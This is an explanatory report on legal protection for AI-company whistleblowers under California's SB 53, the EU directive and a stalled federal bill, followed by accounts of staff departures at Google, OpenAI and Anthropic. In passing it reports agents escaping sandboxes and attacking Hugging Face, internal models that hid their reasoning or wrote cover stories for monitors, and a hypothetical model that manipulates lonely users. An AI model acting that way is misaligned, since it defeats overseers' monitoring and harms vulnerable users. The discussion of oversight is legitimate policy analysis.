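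California partly closed that gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

SB 53 gives most of its new protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds this definition unclear. A court could read it to include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to injury or loss of property. A court could instead limit it to the few people who work directly on catastrophic risk. The definition excludes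 outside evaluation companies and contractors, although developers often hire contractors for red teaming.

A covered employee is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer is putting public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

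These conditions exclude some large dangers. If a criminal directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, the criminal supplies the human oversight, so the attack doesn't count however many patients die. A model that contributes to hundreds of separate deaths over a year may not count either, because no single incident kills more than 50 people. The law also sets no probability threshold, so an employee who thinks there is a 1% chance of a thousand deaths can't tell from the text whether that is a "material" risk. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

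An older section of California's Labor Code protects every employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law, whether or not SB 53's own whistleblower provisions cover her. SB 53 made this protection more useful by creating new legal duties for developers. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An engineer who sees that a large developer has ignored its framework can therefore report a violation of law without having to predict that anyone will die.

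Legal protection depends on who receives a report as well as what it says. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects a covered employee's report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists, academics or the public.

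Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and the company's response with its officers and directors, except any accused in that report. The main text of OpenAI's policy doesn't mention monthly updates on safety concerns, but the law would still require them for a report that meets its test.

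Quarterly updates are better than leaving the board to find out about concerns by accident, but a report that arrives just after one could take three months to reach the directors, and by then the model may already be on sale. LawAI also noticed that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected by the ban on retaliation. If her suspicion is sincere but poorly founded and someone identifies her, she may have no claim under this section even though she used the channel properly.

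SB 53 makes it easier to prove retaliation than ordinary employment law does. If a company fires a covered employee after she reports a concern, she has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from raising concerns. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

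However, the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the minimum revenue for a large frontier developer. The limit for other violations of SB 53 is $1 million. A lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat to the company, but the employee has to bring it.

### The European Union's directive and reporting tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than California's law, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns an actual or very likely breach. She doesn't have to estimate how many people could be killed or injured. A breach can include conduct that technically complies with a rule but defeats its purpose, so the directive covers somewhat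 more reports than a strict test of illegality would.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee can also report directly to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, without using the internal channel first. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It takes anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions through an encrypted mailbox.

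Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. According to OpenAI's policy, its European staff have this protection if the authorities or the company failed to act in time on an earlier report, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if going to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

Most people who review frontier models work in the United States or Britain, so the EU Whistleblower Directive may not protect them. An engineer in San Francisco with a California contract can send a report to the AI Office, but if her employer fires her for it, it isn't clear that any European court could help. Each member state has also passed its own law to implement the directive. Ireland's law, which matters because OpenAI has its European subsidiary there, goes further than the AI Act by covering reports that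 someone has endangered health or safety.

### Federal law and the stalled bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security flaws that might let outsiders steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek her job back and double her lost pay.

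In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to push for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

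A different federal proposal could weaken Californians' existing protection. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that it combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state rules for AI development. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one sponsor's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". General employment laws would probably survive. But if California could no longer require a company to follow its own safety framework, an employee who reported that the company had ignored it would no longer be reporting a violation of state law.

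Until Congress acts, AI employees can sometimes use more general federal rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits companies, including those not listed on a stock exchange, from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to it. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. A developer that tells investors its model passed every safety test, when it knows otherwise, may be committing securities fraud. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the main SEC whistleblower law protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the commission itself, not just to a manager.

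American law also protects most private employees, with or without a union, when they act together to improve their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and contractors. Evaluators who complain jointly about 80-hour weeks before a launch would normally be protected, but they may not be if they complain only about the danger to users. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had acted for the residents and not for themselves or their colleagues.

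### Three employees

Suppose that Larch's developer is a large frontier developer in San Francisco, and that three of its employees are worried about the model.

Ruth tests Larch for biological risks and finds that it can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a known pathogen more dangerous. Her managers decide to launch anyway, and she reports this to the attorney general. Ruth is very likely protected, because assessing such risks is her job, the danger is on California's list, and the law allows reports to the attorney general. She doesn't have to be right, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that Larch gives expert-level help and that one attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A court might disagree with her about how probable the attack has to be.

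Small changes would weaken Ruth's position considerably. If she were a contractor, SB 53 would probably not protect her, although LawAI thinks a long-term, full-time contractor could argue that she is really an employee. If she worked in marketing and had merely seen the transcripts, she would probably not be a covered employee. If, like the evaluator with three successes in 200, she were worried that criminals would use Larch for hacking, the danger itself would fall outside the definition. In the last two cases she should check whether the company has broken its published framework, because any employee can report that.

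Protecting employees from retaliation doesn't mean anyone will stop a launch. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has clear responsibility for these risks.

Owen works on Larch's personality. He notices that it flatters lonely users and makes them feel guilty for ending a conversation, and he reports this to his manager and then to the attorney general. If the behaviour is lawful, he probably has no protection in California, because the harm is spread over many users and isn't one of the three kinds on the list. But the older section of the Labor Code would protect him if he reasonably but mistakenly believed that the behaviour broke a consumer-protection law.

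Under a policy like OpenAI's, Owen's report would count as a safety concern, and the company would have promised not to punish him for making it. Whether he could enforce that promise in court is uncertain, since employers often state that their policies are not contracts. Anthropic's procedure would not cover his report unless the behaviour breached the company's safety policy. The law might protect him better if he worked in another office. New York protects employees who report a serious danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to only one person, and Irish law covers danger to health. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, so a colleague in Paris could be protected if he had good reason to think Larch had used them. The pending federal bill might also help, and Legal 500 cites flattering chatbots that encourage delusions as an example of why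 Congress should pass it.

Ines, an engineer, has seen Larch behave strangely during training. She isn't sure why, so she sends the transcripts to a university researcher she trusts and asks for an opinion. She has the weakest protection of the three, even if Larch turns out to be dangerous. A researcher isn't a permitted recipient under SB 53, and OpenAI's policy, for example, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The European rules on public disclosure may not help either, because a private message to one person isn't clearly a disclosure to the public. If the researcher worked for a federal testing body, Ines could argue that she had told "a federal authority", but she would be taking a considerable risk.

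Ines could have shown the transcripts to a lawyer. Federal law gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity would help her only if she suspected a violation, and a lawyer probably couldn't explain the transcripts.

Ines wanted to find out whether she had good reason to worry before she accused anyone. SB 53 protects an employee who already has reasonable cause, but it doesn't protect the conversation with an independent expert that might have given Ines that cause. Embedded evaluators are already allowed to see confidential material, so they could fill this gap if companies let any employee talk to them freely.

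## Dismissals, resignations and public warnings

Ines, the imaginary engineer who sent Larch's transcripts to an outside researcher, has real counterparts. Since 2020, employees have left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic after disputes about the risks of AI. Some resigned so they could speak publicly, and the companies dismissed others. The companies usually said the dismissed employees had broken a rule, and the employees usually replied that the rule was an excuse.

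### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had introduced datasheets and model cards, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In October 2020, they and several colleagues submitted a paper written with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to an academic conference. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that researchers were neglecting the drawbacks of ever larger language models. According to the paper, training the models used a lot of energy, and the training data over-represented dominant groups and was too large to document properly. The paper also argued that the models strung words together by probability, without understanding them, and that people would read meaning into the result. Google already used a language model in its search engine.

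In November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and how they had reached their decision. She wrote that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. She also e-mailed an internal group for women in the research division and their allies, telling its members to stop writing diversity documents because nothing came of them.

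Kacholia answered on 2 December that Google could not meet the conditions and was "accepting your resignation". She ended Gebru's employment immediately because parts of the group e-mail were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced that Google had fired her, while Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned.

There is some basis for calling Gebru's departure either a resignation or a dismissal. She offered to leave on a date still to be agreed, but Google chose the date itself and gave her e-mail as the reason, which is hard to call a resignation.

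Dean also defended the decision on the paper, writing that its authors had allowed one day for a review that required two weeks and had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google hadn't normally enforced the two-week requirement, and that reviewers usually checked papers for company secrets and left academic referees to judge how they covered earlier research. The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021, with a note that their employer had required some of the seven authors to remove their names.

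Dean may have been right about the missing research, but that doesn't explain very well why Google wanted the paper withdrawn, since authors can fix such gaps by adding references. Reuters offered another explanation that December, when it reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

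Mitchell's case is harder to judge. In January 2021 Google locked her account and said it had detected thousands of files being transferred from it to external accounts. Axios reported that she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, citing violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. It did not publish the evidence. Mitchell said she had used her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal. If the reports are right, she may have broken the rules to document mistreatment.

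Google investigated Gebru's exit but released only the changes it would make, including new procedures for sensitive departures and a clearer process for approving research. According to Reuters, a manager told staff that a questionnaire would help authors assess a paper's risks, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Authors can use a questionnaire to learn earlier whether to expect trouble, but it doesn't stop an executive from rejecting a paper because it is bad for business.

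### OpenAI's exit contracts

The 2024 dispute at OpenAI began over its exit paperwork. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements with no end date and prohibited them from revealing that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser*. He had told Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree but little changed. When he quit in April 2024, he wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

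After Vox's report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It promised to remove the clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the terms. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. His signature shows that the threat was part of OpenAI's formal legal structure, but it doesn't prove that he knew about it, because executives do sign long documents without reading every clause.

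OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that matters less than the company suggested. A departing employee with most of her savings at stake would probably stay quiet even if no one had been punished, and the secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing who was silent because of a contract. The 2024 contracts are the clearest case of a company discouraging criticism, because they set a financial penalty for it.

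### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, and none of the current OpenAI employees used their names. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* includes the full letter. It asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

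- They will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They will set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public and those same bodies, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
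- They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. It would let employees publish secrets if they decided that the internal process had failed, and a company could reasonably worry that some would decide this too soon. The signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate process first, but not everyone will agree on what is adequate.

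OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman, the chief executive, then sat on the committee (SiliconANGLE, 2024), so it might not have reassured an employee with a complaint about him.

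In a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman about the discrepancy between his public comments and reports of what OpenAI had done.

OpenAI has since adopted much of the first principle and a version of the second. The next dispute centred on the third, because it would allow employees to discuss risks with an independent organisation without specifying how anyone would check that they had protected the company's secrets.

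### The leak inquiry at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people could monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, and Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

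That summer, AI researchers were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then removed company secrets and shared it with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had authorised him to talk to.

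Korbak also had a reason to talk to Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that work. The two talked on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he said he was worried about an industry race towards models that nobody could monitor. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter asking OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of the reported design, called "opaque recurrence", on oversight of its agents.

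OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

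### What OpenAI and the researchers say

The three report different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak told the *Journal* that OpenAI had accused him of breaking its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". He understood the third party to be METR. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. KJZZ reported that, according to Korbak, the company put nothing in writing.

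All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues also denied being The Information's source. They argued they had no motive, because the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They wrote that Korbak had followed OpenAI's policies as they stood during an unprecedented investigation, while the company was still developing the rules.

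Wang's explanation is the most specific. An executive had given her access to the recruiting inbox. When she no longer needed access, she asked IT to remove it, but they didn't. Her e-mail program combined that inbox with her own, and in September she accidentally opened a sensitive message. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they wrote that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.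 OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. Presumably it objected to something Wang did with that access, but it hasn't specified what.

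In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to let safety staff talk openly with one another and with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with those experts. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. The researchers had feared that it would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. It also limited which staff the evaluators from Apollo Research could approach, which is probably not the kind of rule the researchers wanted.

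### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The public still doesn't know what information the three allegedly mishandled. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, whereas the *Journal* described an investigation into the design of OpenAI's models. An infrastructure diagram might have come up naturally while Korbak was helping METR reconstruct how agents had escaped from their sandboxes.

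OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether Greenblatt received any secrets, which policies it applied, or whether it found out who had spoken to The Information. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The three mention rumours about a board-level memo that OpenAI never raised with them. It is unclear what happened to the other employees the security team questioned.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the dismissals on 29 October, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information.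 News coverage up to late November mentioned no lawsuit, formal complaint or official finding about the dismissals.

A lawsuit might force OpenAI to produce its evidence, but it could be hard for the three to win. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

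### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, avoided an argument about company secrets by resigning and talking mostly about the industry in general. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* reproduces the post.

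Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too, so it is hard to see how the post would have made him richer. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

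He acknowledged that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. In an interview with Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he argued that competition creates an incentive to do so, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The press called him a whistleblower, but he was giving his opinion about where the industry was going, not reporting a particular act of wrongdoing.

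Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. *The Irish Times*, reprinting *The New York Times*, quotes a message from another employee: "It's what we've all been saying." Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. Hubinger kept his job after publicly agreeing with Coxon, so at least some employees can say such things without resigning.

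### The staff warnings of November 2026

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

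OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It cited a recent model whose pre-training it had delayed to improve security. In the answers Axios published, neither company denied that its staff held these views. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article contains no reply from executives to the allegation about profits.

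Two dozen consistent sources are hard to dismiss as one person's grudge. Outsiders can't check much else, because the sources are anonymous and may not all be employees, and the article doesn't name the models, describe the tests or give failure rates. "Many" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of it. Some of the claims fit OpenAI's own report that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. But a model that can leave something out when told to is less alarming than one that invents a cover story unprompted.

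In its reply, Anthropic also raises a fair objection to one proposed solution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased models, so a company that stops releasing models but keeps using them would still run a serious risk.

### Comparing the departures

| Person | Dispute about AI | Stated ground for the exit | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | Whether a critical paper was fit to publish | Resignation; an e-mail unfit for a manager | The paper and most of the key e-mails |
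| Mitchell, 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru and her team's work | Removing confidential files | Both sides' statements |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Whether OpenAI would act responsibly | His own loss of confidence | The exit contracts and OpenAI's retraction |
| Korbak, 2026 | Outside access and models that are hard to monitor | Mishandling sensitive information | Both sides' statements and METR's report |
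| Balesni, 2026 | The same | The same | Both sides' statements |
| Wang, 2026 | The pace of AI development | The same; she was told it concerned an executive's e-mail | Both sides' statements |
| Coxon, 2026 | Whether the industry is gambling with lives | His own objection to the race | His post and interviews |

For every dismissal in the table, the company cited conduct or the handling of information, as Google also did with Blake Lemoine. The people who resigned could cite their opinions because they didn't have to justify leaving to anyone else. The best-documented disputes are those in which someone published the original contracts or emails, but almost no such documents have been published about the 2026 dismissals.

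### A real breach or a pretext

A company that dismisses someone for an opinion has a reason not to say so, because many people consider such a dismissal retaliation. At OpenAI, it would also break the company's own written promise. A breach of confidentiality is a more acceptable reason to give. If an employer gives a reason like this to hide the real one, it is called a pretext.

But critics can also get into trouble over information for innocent reasons. Because the company owns nearly all the evidence, an evaluator who distrusts her managers is more likely to copy files or ask an outsider for advice. Mitchell's search for messages about Gebru may be an example. Someone who raises a legitimate concern can still mishandle a secret, and the company can't be expected to ignore this just because she is a critic.

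Rules that many people break cause a further problem, because a company can enforce them selectively. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Suppose that 200 employees use them for work, and 50 of those are known critics of the company. If it dismissed three of the 200 at random, the probability that all three would be critics is

50/200 × 49/199 × 48/198 = 1.5%

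A result like that would be weaker evidence of a pretext than it looks. Critics in safety teams also talk to outside researchers more than most employees do, so even an honest inquiry into outside contacts would mostly find critics. The fair comparison is with uncritical employees who had just as much outside contact. If an uncritical engineer used disappearing messages to discuss work with a friend at another company and got only a warning, the case for a pretext would be much stronger.

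At OpenAI, 394 employees had signed the petition to slow AI development that Wang supported, and the company evidently didn't dismiss them all. In a post quoted by thezvi, Korbak wrote before his dismissal that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. These facts are evidence against OpenAI punishing criticism in general, but it could still have wanted to get rid of three unusually effective critics, two of whom had close ties to outside investigators.

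OpenAI could settle several factual questions without revealing any secrets. The e-mail server's logs should show how often Wang opened the executive's messages, and the IT department should have her request to remove the access. Balesni's authorisation to talk to Greenblatt may exist in an e-mail or a Slack message. A dated copy of the policy would show whether it covered Signal when Korbak used it. An outside lawyer or the board's Safety and Security Committee could read these records and publish a short conclusion, preferably after hearing from the three. The deleted messages are harder to resolve because they might have contained either a leak or proof that there wasn't one. OpenAI had good reason to dislike the use of such messages in a sensitive investigation, particularly as regulators were beginning to ask for its records.

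The timing doesn't settle which account is right. The inquiry followed a real leak within weeks, which fits OpenAI's account, but it also followed a summer in which the three had pressed for more outside access and slower development, which fits theirs. OpenAI's later statements were vaguer than its first explanation but didn't contradict it.

The strongest point against OpenAI is that the three dismissed employees say they never received a written explanation. The company said publicly that it keeps employment matters private, and thezvi, who is very critical of the dismissals, accepts that there may be legal and ethical reasons for this. But privacy is no reason to withhold the details from the three employees themselves. A cautious lawyer might still advise against writing anything down before a possible lawsuit, so the lack of a written explanation is some evidence of a pretext but well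 short of proof.

OpenAI's record makes people less willing to trust it. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning the board about security. That dispute has never been settled in public either, so the two cases can't confirm a pattern.

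### Whether the dismissals silenced other staff

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. In a thread quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang wrote that the message to employees was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

The claim is plausible, because an employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke can't be sure she is following it. But the direct evidence is weak, because it comes second-hand from people in a dispute with the company, and the colleagues they describe haven't spoken publicly. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, not known what happened, or thought it improper to discuss colleagues.

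There is some evidence on the other side. People talked to Axios in November, less than two months after the dismissals, and OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra only days before them. Anonymous interviews don't show that people feel safe, though, because an employee who will speak to a reporter only anonymously may be more frightened of her managers than one who complains to them openly.

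OpenAI could measure the effect fairly easily by comparing the number of safety concerns that reached its compliance team, and the share that were anonymous, before and after 1 October. Embedded evaluators could report how many employees declined to talk to them. A confidential survey by an outside firm would be better still, because a fall in complaints might mean that people were afraid or that they had less to complain about.
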